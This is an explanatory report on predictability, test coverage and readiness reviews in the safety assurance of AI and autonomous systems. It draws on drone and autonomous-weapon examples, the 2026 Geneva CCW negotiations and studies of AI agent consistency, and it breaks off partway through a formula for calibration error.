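# Predictability and test coverage in the safety assurance of AI and autonomous systems

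## What do predictability, test coverage and readiness mean?

Safety assurance means gathering and weighing evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have done this for aircraft, medical devices and weapons for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes it harder because an autonomous system chooses its own actions, sometimes in situations its designers never imagined, so nobody can check its behaviour against a full list of programmed responses. The people who approve such systems ask whether anyone can foresee what the system will do (predictability) and how far its tests cover the situations it will meet in use (test coverage). They weigh the answers at a readiness review, a formal decision point where reviewers examine the evidence before a system moves to its next stage, such as field trials or release.

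Suppose a company has built a drone that flies itself along road bridges, photographs the structure and reports cracks, and a highways authority must decide whether to let it work without a pilot. In 400 trial flights, all on dry summer days, the drone completed 380 inspections. On the other 20 it lost track of its position and landed early, twice on the carriageway. The authority can do very little with the 95% success rate alone. If all 20 failures came in strong gusts, it can avoid most of the problem by grounding the drone on gusty days, but it can't do that if nobody can find a pattern in the failures. In either case, the authority has learned almost nothing about how the drone would perform in rain or in winter.

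The authority wants assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the drone has a required property, here safety. It will grant or refuse approval for an operating domain, which is the set of conditions and tasks the approval covers, such as places, weather, users and missions. Test coverage is the share of that domain that testing has sampled, according to a stated way of counting.

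### Predicting what, by whom, and how far ahead

Predictability is the degree to which a stated observer can correctly foresee what a system will do, including when and how it will fail, under stated conditions. Nobody can check a claim of predictability that omits the observer or the conditions, but people often omit them. *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), described "significant ambiguity" about what the word means for an intelligent system, even though it is central to the debate on autonomous weapons.

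Some of that ambiguity arises because people don't say what they are trying to predict. It could be the output itself, such as the drone's exact path or the wording of a chatbot's reply, or it could be whether the system succeeds at its task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that sets out predictability as a research field, mostly recommends predicting success, safety or some other measurable result, which it calls a validity indicator. People often use AI because they cannot produce the output themselves. A company that uses a language model to write a marketing speech may want the speech to be surprising, but it still wants to know in advance that the speech will contain nothing offensive.

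Success and harm need separate predictions too. The drone might complete its inspection without error but put children at risk by flying low over a school playground. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) describes predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" This includes both correct and incorrect outcomes, because a system with no design errors may still produce results that are formally correct but unwanted and impossible to foresee at deployment.

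Predictability also depends on the observer. The drone's designer has the flight logs and source code, the operator may have had a two-day course, and the motorist under the bridge has had no training. The same drone can be predictable to one of them and baffling to another. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* says the predictor can also be a separate statistical model built from past test results, or the system itself, estimating its own chances of success. Such self-estimates can be judged by their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and their discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate the tasks a system gets right from those it gets wrong. If the drone's software gave every one of the 400 flights a confidence of 95%, it would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, because successful and failed flights would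 all have the same score.

Predictability also depends on whether the forecast is for the next ten seconds of flight, the whole inspection, or a fleet over a year, though longer forecasts are not always harder. *Limits to prediction* explains that in weather, small differences in starting conditions amplify, so any imprecision in measurement reduces accuracy more the further ahead one forecasts. Yet the authority may find it easier to forecast how many flights will fail in a year than whether Tuesday's flight will fail. UNIDIR uses the phrase "known unknowns" for failures of autonomous systems that are inevitable and impossible to anticipate, and the phrase fits this case because people can predict that a failure will happen but not which one.

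### The formal definition

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* puts these choices into a formula. It defines the unpredictability of a system in use, written ℚ, as the lowest average penalty that any predictor from a fixed family can achieve:

$$\mathbb{Q}(p,\mathcal{H}_{\le t},\mathcal{F}_b)\;=\;\min_{\hat p\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_b}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,S\big(\hat p(V_{t+h}\mid H_{\le t}),\,v\big)\Big]$$

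Here V is the result of interest, such as 1 if the drone completes its inspection and 0 if it does not. The subscript t + h means that the result comes h steps after the present moment t, so h is the prediction horizon. H is the history of tasks, systems, users, outputs and results up to now. The true probabilities of the results, given the history, are p, and a predictor's estimate of them is p̂. S is a scoring rule, a penalty that compares the forecast with the actual result v and is lowest on average when the forecast matches the true probabilities. The average is over the histories ℋ that the system may meet and the results that may follow. 𝓕 with the subscript b is the family of predictors that can be built within a budget b of data, computing power or time. A ℚ of zero means that some predictor in this family forecasts every result correctly and with full confidence.

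The paper illustrates the role of the family with six imaginary self-driving cars that have the same average performance, 62.5%. A simple curve gives good forecasts for car A using only how winding the road is, and for car B using only fog. Forecasts for cars C and D need both variables. For E and F, no simple curve in those two variables helps much. Despite the equal averages, a passenger driving into foggy mountains has good reason to prefer the cars whose failures follow a pattern.

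So ℚ depends on more than the machine. It can fall when an analyst finds a better warning sign, even if the drone's software hasn't changed, and it can rise in winter because the histories are different then. This makes it hard to assign a predictability grade to a product.

A system that always fails has a ℚ of zero, since the constant forecast "it will fail" is always right. The paper therefore combines low unpredictability with high expected performance in a validity envelope, which is the largest part of the range of cases in which average performance stays above one threshold and the predictor's average penalty stays below another. Analysts estimate this envelope from evidence. An authority chooses the operating domain, and a cautious authority keeps it inside the envelope.

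### How UNIDIR divides the concept

The military debate divides predictability differently. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study, pairs predictability with understandability, meaning that a military AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can follow. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, draw on that study to examine drones that circle over an area before they strike, and set out its two dimensions of predictability. The technical dimension is whether a system performs its task as accurately and reliably as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. The operational dimension is how well people can anticipate its individual actions.

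For the bridge drone, technical predictability would mean that the 95% success rate from the trials stays near 95% in service. Operational predictability would mean that the operator can tell what the drone will do at the next pier. A drone can be technically predictable without being operationally predictable, and much confusion comes from showing a stable success rate to people who are worried about individual actions.

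Bode and Watts report that Holland Michel traces unpredictability to the complexity of the task, the complexity of the environment, and the number of systems that interact. A system that learns during a mission is even less predictable, because it may acquire behaviours that nobody has tested. Such a system is adaptive, meaning that its behaviour changes after testing because it learns in use or because its makers retrain or update it.

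*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of the institute's work, adds that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, because it depends on the environment and on the observer's capacity to understand the system. The formula above accounts for the observer through the family of predictors and for the environment through the histories. Holland Michel's own recommendations are in some tension with this view, since they include standardised metrics for grading predictability, according to the summary in *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*. The two positions are compatible if each grade is reported with the observer and conditions it applies to.

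Spazian and colleagues call autonomous weapons inherently unpredictable. That is a stronger claim than the formal definition supports, because ℚ can be high or low for any class of system. The claim still has some merit in war, because an enemy has good reason to create conditions that the testers never saw, whereas a drone inspecting a bridge for cracks will rarely face anyone trying to do that.

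### Determinism, reliability, robustness and explainability

Four other words often stand in for predictability, and each of them can come apart from it.

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. *Predictability*, a web essay about computers that must respond on time, criticises engineers who treat "deterministic" and "predictable" as synonyms, and places determinism at the top of a scale of predictability. That placement holds for an observer with unlimited resources. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a deterministic system has zero unpredictability if the family of predictors being considered includes every computable one, but that finding the right predictor would be intractable in practice. Even slightly imprecise measurements can prevent a forecaster from predicting the output of a deterministic weather simulation. Conversely,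 a random process can be predictable in aggregate. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even the best forecaster will often be wrong about the next toss, but the number of heads in a thousand tosses will fall between about 670 and 730 roughly 19 times in 20.

Consistency, which is related to determinism, is how similarly a system behaves when testers repeat the same task under the same conditions. Testers can observe it directly. A system can also fail consistently, for example if a drone clips the same pier on every run.

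Reliability is the rate at which a system does its job. A drone that fails on every flight is unreliable but predictable, so the claim in the glossary of the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, that more reliable systems are more predictable does not hold in general. High reliability does lower the average forecasting error, however, by making failures rare. A forecaster who gives the bridge drone a 95% chance of success before every flight has an average squared error of 0.0475, where zero is perfect. Forecasting 50% for a drone that succeeds half the time gives an error of 0.25. But in both cases the forecaster still cannot tell which flights will fail, and a safety assessor cares about those flights.

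Robustness means that a system keeps performing well when conditions change. A drone that fails whenever it rains is not robust, but its operators can use a weather forecast to predict the failures and avoid them.

Explainability concerns the reasons for an output, and a system can be easy to explain even when its errors are hard to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with a classifier that always gives the same label. Inspection software that reports "no crack" for every photograph would be one example. It is easy to explain how the software works and to predict every report, but predicting which reports will be wrong requires finding the cracks, which is the task the software was meant to do. Conversely, an opaque neural network may fail only in strong gusts, in which case a wind gauge is enough to predict its failures.

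### Testing, the assurance case and the review

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, defines testers' terms in plain language. A test checks one function against a pass mark. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, for example whether a drone holds its position within the stated distance. Validation checks whether the system meets the user's need, for example whether bridge engineers can act on the drone's crack reports.

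The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also divides testing into stages, from the contractor's own tests through developmental and operational testing to further tests after the customer has accepted the system. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check the system against its specification while the design can still change, often under controlled conditions. In operational testing, people like the intended users try the complete system in realistic conditions. Developers and operational testers sometimes plan tests together and share the data, which is called integrated testing, though the term can also mean testing an AI component inside the complete system. Testing maturity describes how far the work has moved from components and simulation to the complete system in realistic use, and how stable the results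 have become.

An assurance case combines the results into a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Dstl insists that whoever writes a case look for evidence against the system as well as for it, and suspects that anyone who has found none has not looked hard enough. A case may also rely on runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor watches a complex controller during operation and switches to a safe fallback when the system is about to cross a limit. For the drone, that might mean a basic circuit that backs it away from the structure. A case can also go out of date, so Dstl calls for new tests after every change to data, algorithm or hardware.

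A readiness review needs findings on both how the system behaves and how much the testers tried, because neither can replace the other. Suppose the highways authority sorts its conditions by three levels of wind, three types of bridge, dry or wet weather, and day or dusk, which gives 36 combinations. The company's 400 flights took place in dry daylight, at every wind level and on every type of bridge, so they covered nine of the 36, or 25%. If four-fifths of the authority's inspections happen in dry daylight, the same flights cover 80% of expected use. Both figures are correct, so anyone reporting coverage needs to say how they counted it. Code coverage is a different measure, the share of program code that tests execute. A neural network runs much the same code on every photograph, so one sunny flight could execute nearly all of it.

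Even if an analyst can forecast failures well in the nine tested combinations, performance in the other 27 remains unknown. The Department of Defense lists among its main difficulties that black-box components, whose inner workings testers cannot inspect, lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. Flying in all 36 combinations would give the authority the failure rate in every kind of weather, but if the failures had no pattern, it still could not predict which flight would end on the carriageway.

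No standard score combines the two findings, so reviewers have to consider them together. They can respond by narrowing the conditions for approval. If the authority approves the drone for dry daylight only, coverage by combinations rises from 25% to 100% without any more test flights. The drone then can't be flown in the wet or at dusk, and someone has to be able to tell before take-off whether rain is coming.

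## Why do safety assessors want predictable behaviour?

Before anyone tests a machine for safety, engineers usually list the ways it could hurt someone, which is called hazard analysis. They can start from an accident and work back to the faults that would cause it (fault tree analysis), or start from each part and ask what happens when it fails (failure mode and effects analysis). For the bridge drone, the list might include a flat battery and a lost position signal. The engineers then design a safeguard against each entry, such as a reserve battery and an automatic landing on the verge, and test whether the drone and its safeguards work.

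All of this depends on foresight, because designers only add safeguards against failures that are on the list. The tests depend on foresight too, though less obviously, because the drone will meet far more situations in service than anyone can test beforehand. The tested cases have to represent the untested ones, and they can only do that if the drone also behaves regularly in the situations between them.

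Suppose the drone stayed 3 metres from the pier in trials at wind speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second, and the engineers know that its clearance changes by at most half a metre for each extra metre per second of wind. Any speed between the two lies within 2 metres per second of a tested one, so the drone will keep at least 2 metres clear throughout that range. In symbols:

$$m(x)\;\ge\;m(t)-L\,d(x,t)$$

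Here m(t) is the safety margin in a tested condition t, m(x) is the margin in an untested condition x, d(x,t) is the distance between the two conditions, and L is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance. If L is small, engineers can draw conclusions about a wide range of conditions from a few tests. If nobody knows L, the two trials are evidence about little beyond the two wind speeds tested.

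For a steel beam, physics supplies something like L. Conventional software is not smooth in this way, because a program can do one thing at 7.9 metres per second and something quite different at 8. But an engineer can read the code, find the line that contains the number 8, and test speeds on both sides of 8.

### Where the argument breaks for learned components

A large neural network usually offers neither kind of help. The drone's crack detector learned its behaviour from thousands of photographs, so an engineer cannot find a line of code that deals with shadows or wet concrete. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* compares relying on such systems to a lottery, partly because of adversarial examples, inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a system fail.

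Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the difficulty with AI systems begins before testing. They examine the assurance cases that engineers developed for aircraft, railways and nuclear power. Such a case divides a claim like "the control system is acceptably safe" into smaller claims about parts and operating conditions, and supports each one with design checks, coverage results or proofs. It assumes that the system behaves as specified and that engineers have analysed every hazard. Neither assumption holds for a language model that learned by predicting the next word. The model has no full specification of its behaviour, and developers discover much of what it can do only after training. The hazard list is therefore incomplete from the start, and so are the safeguards and tests that engineers base on it.

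Lee and colleagues say that classical cases need two kinds of predictability: the same inputs produce the same outputs, and engineers understand how the components behave. A neural network with fixed settings can meet the first condition, determinism. It usually fails the second, so engineers lose their reason to trust how it behaves on inputs between those they tested. Lee and colleagues also concede that engineers have long built cases around probabilities, human operators and drift in use, so the contrast with older engineering is less sharp than it first looks.

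Developers often resort to arguing that the new system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. That may be a fair reason to approve a drone, but it doesn't help the operator decide whether to fly it on a given day.

Assessors are often better served by bounds on a system's behaviour than by strict repeatability. Suppose the drone's route planner tries routes at random and takes the first safe one. The company could fix the random numbers so that identical inputs always give an identical route, but the authority would gain little because wind and light never repeat exactly. The authority could also insist on one fixed route between piers, but then the drone would have to give up whenever a scaffold stood in the way. The authority needs the drone to stay 2 metres from the structure and off the carriageway whichever route it takes, and a trusted monitor can hold it to those bounds.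 This works when someone can write the bound down and measure it during operation. Distance is easy to measure, but a ban on offensive remarks by a chatbot is much harder to put into a monitor.

### A frequent failure with a warning, or a rare one without

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the bolder claim that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. A system that fails more often may still be safer than one that fails less often, if people can predict its failures and act on the warning.

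Suppose two drones are each assigned the same 1,000 inspections. Gusts affect 100 of the flights, and the first drone fails on half of those and no others. The second drone fails on only 10 of the 1,000, with no pattern that anyone can find. The authority puts a wind gauge on each bridge, and the first drone's operator cancels a flight whenever the gauge gives a warning. The gauges correctly give warnings for 95 of the 100 gusty flights and raise false alarms for 45 calm ones. The other five gusty flights go ahead, and an average of 2.5 of them fail.

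| | Failures | Cancelled flights |
|---|---|---|
| First drone, no gauge | 50 | 0 |
| First drone with gauge | 2.5 | 140 |
| Second drone | 10 | 0 |

If H is the harm from a failure and C the harm from a cancellation, the total harm is 2.5H + 140C for the first drone with its gauge and 10H for the second. The first is the better choice when 7.5H is more than 140C, which means one failure must be worse than about 19 cancellations. That is plausible for a drone that could come down on a busy road, but not for one that photographs crops in an empty field. So predictability is not always more important than performance. The paper's six cars with equal average performance support only the weaker claim that the more predictable system is preferable when all else is equal.

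The gauge also has to detect gusts reliably. If it detected fewer than 80 of the 100 gusty flights, the first drone would have more failures than the second, and the cancelled flights would be a further disadvantage.

Some safeguards work without any warning of a failure. If both drones have a parachute that prevents four-fifths of the harm from any failure, the break-even point rises from about 19 cancellations to about 93. Knowing what causes a failure is most useful when the only good protection is to avoid those conditions. Failures can also cluster in ways that don't show up in the averages. If the gauges stop working during a storm, a whole fleet of the first drone could come down in one afternoon, whereas the second drone's failures would probably be spread over the year.

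People also become answerable for a failure once they can foresee it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that liability for damage usually depends on whether someone could have avoided a foreseeable risk. It adds that the test should be whether any available diligent method could have predicted the harm, regardless of what the designer predicted. A company that has the gust data and flies its drone anyway is in a worse position than one whose drone failed without warning.

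Predictable behaviour can still be harmful. For example, the drone might fly low over the school playground on every approach. A forecast of this lets the authority refuse approval or make the company change the route, but the children are no safer unless the authority acts on it.

### When an opponent knows the pattern

The wind gauge works partly because nobody controls the wind. Suppose a military drone fails in smoke the way the first drone fails in gusts, and its smoke sensor is as reliable as the wind gauge. An enemy who learns this will make smoke. If there is smoke on all 1,000 missions, the operator cancels 950 and half of the remaining 50 fail, so the drone completes 25. A drone with the second type of failure, which the enemy can't provoke, would complete 990.

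Regular actions can be a weakness even when nothing fails. A guard robot that visits ten gates in a fixed order will never catch an intruder who has watched it for a night. If it picks each gate at random, the intruder has a one-in-ten chance of meeting it at whichever gate he chooses, however long he has watched. The robot's owner can't predict the next gate either, but can predict how often the robot will visit each gate and that it will stay inside the fence, which is what a safety assessor would want to know.

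A system's next move can be unpredictable to an opponent while its effects remain predictable to its owner. This reduces the conflict between the two aims but doesn't remove it, because an enemy who captures a weapon can run it thousands of times and may become better at forecasting its failures than the soldiers who use it.

### What a commander has to foresee

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of fighting, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Commanders must make these judgements before an attack, so they have to predict its effects. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer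 robots’?* (2026).

Suppose a commander wants to send such a weapon to destroy radar trucks in a valley. Tests suggest that it mistakes a bus for a radar truck once in 200 encounters, and ten buses an hour use the valley road. The commander can expect about one attack on a bus for every 20 hours of flight, and can weigh that risk against the value of destroying the radars or wait until the road is closed. If nobody knows what the weapon mistakes for a radar truck, or how often, the commander can't estimate the risk. The weapon's exact flight path hardly matters to this decision.

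A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security told governments in Geneva on 2 September 2026 that predictability is "an implicit operational necessity", according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The speaker said that the duties to take precautions and to assess collateral damage presuppose that people can foresee the effects of an attack, although treaties on humanitarian law do not list predictability as a separate requirement.

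William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, questions whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how the system reached them. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he argues that the system may have got the right answers for the wrong reasons, and that the same logic could later lead to disaster. In the valley example, the weapon might have spared the buses in its tests only because they were all white. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds according to what a system is for and how bad a mistake would be. He suggests that a decision to use a nuclear weapon might need ten out of ten, but he doesn't explain how testers would distinguish a seven from an eight.

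The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, extends the argument to the choice of targets. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) backed a ban on using autonomous weapons when people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also supported requiring the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC regards these provisions as putting the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

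It also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Part of its reasoning is that other objects can stop being lawful targets after a commander launches the weapon, a risk that is much lower with a tank. For example, a civilian bus is a lawful target while an army uses it to move troops, but it may be back in purely civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The weapon could then do exactly what its makers expected and still hit a protected object.

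### The wording in Geneva

The governments were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had spent three years on a draft about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). As of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) banned the use of these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires, though it did not contain the word "predictable". It also directed states to ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A separate paragraph banned attacks on civilians and civilian objects, so an attack on a school would be prohibited even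 if the weapon behaved exactly as planned.

This wording works well because it specifies who must foresee what. It also lets a commander pass the test by setting bounds on an operation, without forecasting each of the weapon's moves.

The arguments in September were largely about the word "predictable". A July 2026 draft had added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 3 September, the chair introduced a revised version and acknowledged that some delegations thought the terms had no agreed place in humanitarian law and no shared interpretation. The United Kingdom had said the day before that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. It asked for "sufficiently" before "predictable", and Australia suggested "adequately". The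 United States preferred to delete the whole clause but was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion because it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to compliance with the law.

Turkey's complaint was more technical. In the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, its delegate calls absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for learning systems and warns that the clause could be read literally as requiring a guarantee that no complex system can give, "human operator or otherwise". Pakistan replied that it was not asking for absolute predictability, but that people could not anticipate a weapon's effects unless its behaviour was somewhat predictable. Switzerland asked how an army could comply with humanitarian law, or assess collateral damage, if it could not predict what its systems would do.

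Turkey is right that people are unpredictable too. Boothby answers that investigators can usually identify and understand a human mistake, and others can learn from it, but investigators may not find out in time, or at all, what went wrong inside an AI system.

The complaint about vagueness is fair, and adding "adequately" does little to fix it, because a weapons tester would know that there is a threshold but not its value. A speaker for Nottingham University defined predictability as reliably anticipating a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. This is better because it separates predictability from reliability, which the speaker defined as the probability of correct function. However, it doesn't specify who does the anticipating, and an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody foresaw. The speaker for Utrecht University had proposed writing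 the substance of each idea into the relevant rules instead of relying on labels. On that view, the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate is already a predictability rule, and it would remain even if the states could not agree on the disputed clause.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented it the following week, he described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, and did not use the word "predictability". In the same transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria regretted the loss of important paragraphs and the last-minute changes that a few delegations demanded. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons.

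On 21 November 2026, the treaty's review conference in Geneva gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts can recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and urged states to adopt a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Anyone who drafts such a ban will have to define "predictable" by deciding how accurately, and in what conditions, a commander must be able to foresee a weapon's effects.

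## How consistently does a system behave, and does it know when it will fail?

The Geneva drafts set no numerical standard for how accurately anyone must foresee a system's behaviour, but researchers have begun to measure how predictable AI agents are. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a booking database, that let it carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Most published tests report only the share of tasks an agent completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this figure can be the same for an agent that always fails on the same ten tasks and one that fails on a different ten each day.

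The Princeton University study takes four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, safety and predictability. The researchers measured robustness by making tools fail, changing data formats and rephrasing requests. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows. Predictability here means whether the agent's confidence indicates that it has succeeded. This is narrower than predictability in general because only the agent makes the prediction, and an engineer with a log of past failures might make better predictions.

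The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, and after each attempt the researchers prompted it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

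### Scoring consistency

To score outcome consistency, testers repeat each task, note the share of attempts that succeed, and measure how far that share is from an even split. They then average over all the tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t-1\right)^2$$

T is the number of tasks and p̂ is the share of successful attempts at task t. A task scores 0 if half the attempts succeed and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if four-fifths succeed. It scores 1 if all attempts succeed or all fail, because an operator can predict the outcome in either case.

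The consistency score is easier to interpret in terms of how often two attempts at the same task give different results. If an agent succeeds with probability p, two attempts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the score is 1 minus twice that probability. At p = 0.8, two attempts differ 32% of the time.

The formula in an early version of the study scored a task zero if even one of its five results differed from the rest. Four readers noticed the mistake, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online leaderboard, explains the correction. Consistency figures from the early version can't be compared with the current ones.

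Using only five attempts per task causes a smaller distortion. An agent whose attempts were all coin tosses should score 0, but five tosses can never split evenly, so its average score would be 0.2. Princeton chose to describe the attempts it observed rather than estimate the underlying probabilities. That is good enough for ranking agents, but an assessor wants to know about the next attempt. The leaderboard's consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. If the attempts are independent, correcting for having only five lowers this range to about 0.44 to 0.84. Two new attempts at the same task would then have different outcomes about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent.

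*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, provides an accidental check on these figures. Two of its set-ups used the same coding model and differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so their first attempts should have had the same results. On 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), one set-up's first attempt passed and the other's failed. With a second model, the first attempts differed on 12.7% of tasks.

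Disagreement on this scale also affects headline scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at 500 software repair tasks, with ten attempts per task for each of 12 combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). An agent's score on the whole benchmark varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a developer who runs the benchmark once and announces a two-point gain may have had a lucky run.

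They also counted how many tasks an agent solves at least once in five attempts, called pass@5, and how many it solves all five times, called pass^5. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. If it had been perfectly consistent, both would have been 34.4%. The agent therefore consistently solved some tasks and failed others, but for 37% of tasks, five attempts would give a mix of successes and failures. An operator who can easily check the results can rerun the agent until it succeeds, provided that failed attempts do no damage. Without such a check, the share of tasks the operator can count on is closer to 15.5%.

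Models are not fully reliable even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a new Google DeepMind test that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model, from a rival company, scores 92.4%.

### Larger models and consistent failure

Rabanser and colleagues also compared the steps that agents took. Across repeated attempts, agents chose similar kinds of action but varied the order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". The amount of computing agents used also varied, especially on GAIA. Such variation matters to an auditor who has to reconstruct how a refund was approved, or to a company with a fixed budget. It matters less for open-ended work. The researchers accept that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and they suggest leaving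 out or reweighting any measure that conflicts with a system's purpose.

Their most surprising result is that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to reach a solution and therefore varies more between attempts. That may be true, but the formula could also produce some of this pattern, because a weak model that fails a task on all five attempts gets a perfect consistency score for it. On the leaderboard, the least accurate agent completes only 16.7% of tasks but has a consistency score of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. The score of 0.55 belongs to an agent that completes about half its tasks, the success rate at which results can vary most.

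*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relationship among stronger agents, where the more accurate ones were also more consistent. The team, which overlaps with Princeton's, tested five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 on 39 tasks that involve rerunning the code behind scientific papers. Both findings fit a curve in which consistency is high for agents that nearly always fail, dips in the middle and rises again near perfect accuracy. Testing whether size itself makes a model erratic would require comparing large and small models with the same success rate on the same tasks.

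High consistency is weak evidence that an answer is right. Developers sometimes ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement between the answers as a sign of confidence, but *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) warns that this signal is unreliable. A model may misinterpret a question in the same way each time.

### Why attempts differ at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, but results still varied.

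Part of the reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors, so rounding alone doesn't explain the variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes repeating one large calculation 1,000 times on a graphics processor and getting identical results every time. The order changes because servers process requests from many customers together, in batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the processor divides up its sums. Two customers who send the same question at different moments can therefore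 get slightly different probabilities. This usually doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is more probable.

Each token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed token can redirect the rest of an answer. When an agent searches for information, a slightly different query also brings back different pages for it to read. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different strategies.

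The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy varied when only the batch size or the number of processors changed. The standard deviation reached 12.6 percentage points for one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition, but was at most 1.6 points for each of the four models on a larger set of mathematics problems.

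Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, as Thinking Machines Lab proposes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed does not remove the numerical differences, because the seed controls only the random choice between tokens. Neither measure stops a website from changing between attempts.

Setting the temperature to zero can also lower an agent's success rate. DeepSWE-preview's success rate with one scaffold fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero, and its results varied about as much as before. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who needs a higher temperature for accuracy may get less reliable behaviour than they measured in their study.

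### Three ways to score confidence

A hospital or an airline could tolerate some inconsistency if the agent flagged the attempts that went wrong. Whether the agent does this depends on its calibration and discrimination.

To measure calibration error, testers sort the attempts into groups by stated confidence. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share that succeeded, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

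$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\right|$$

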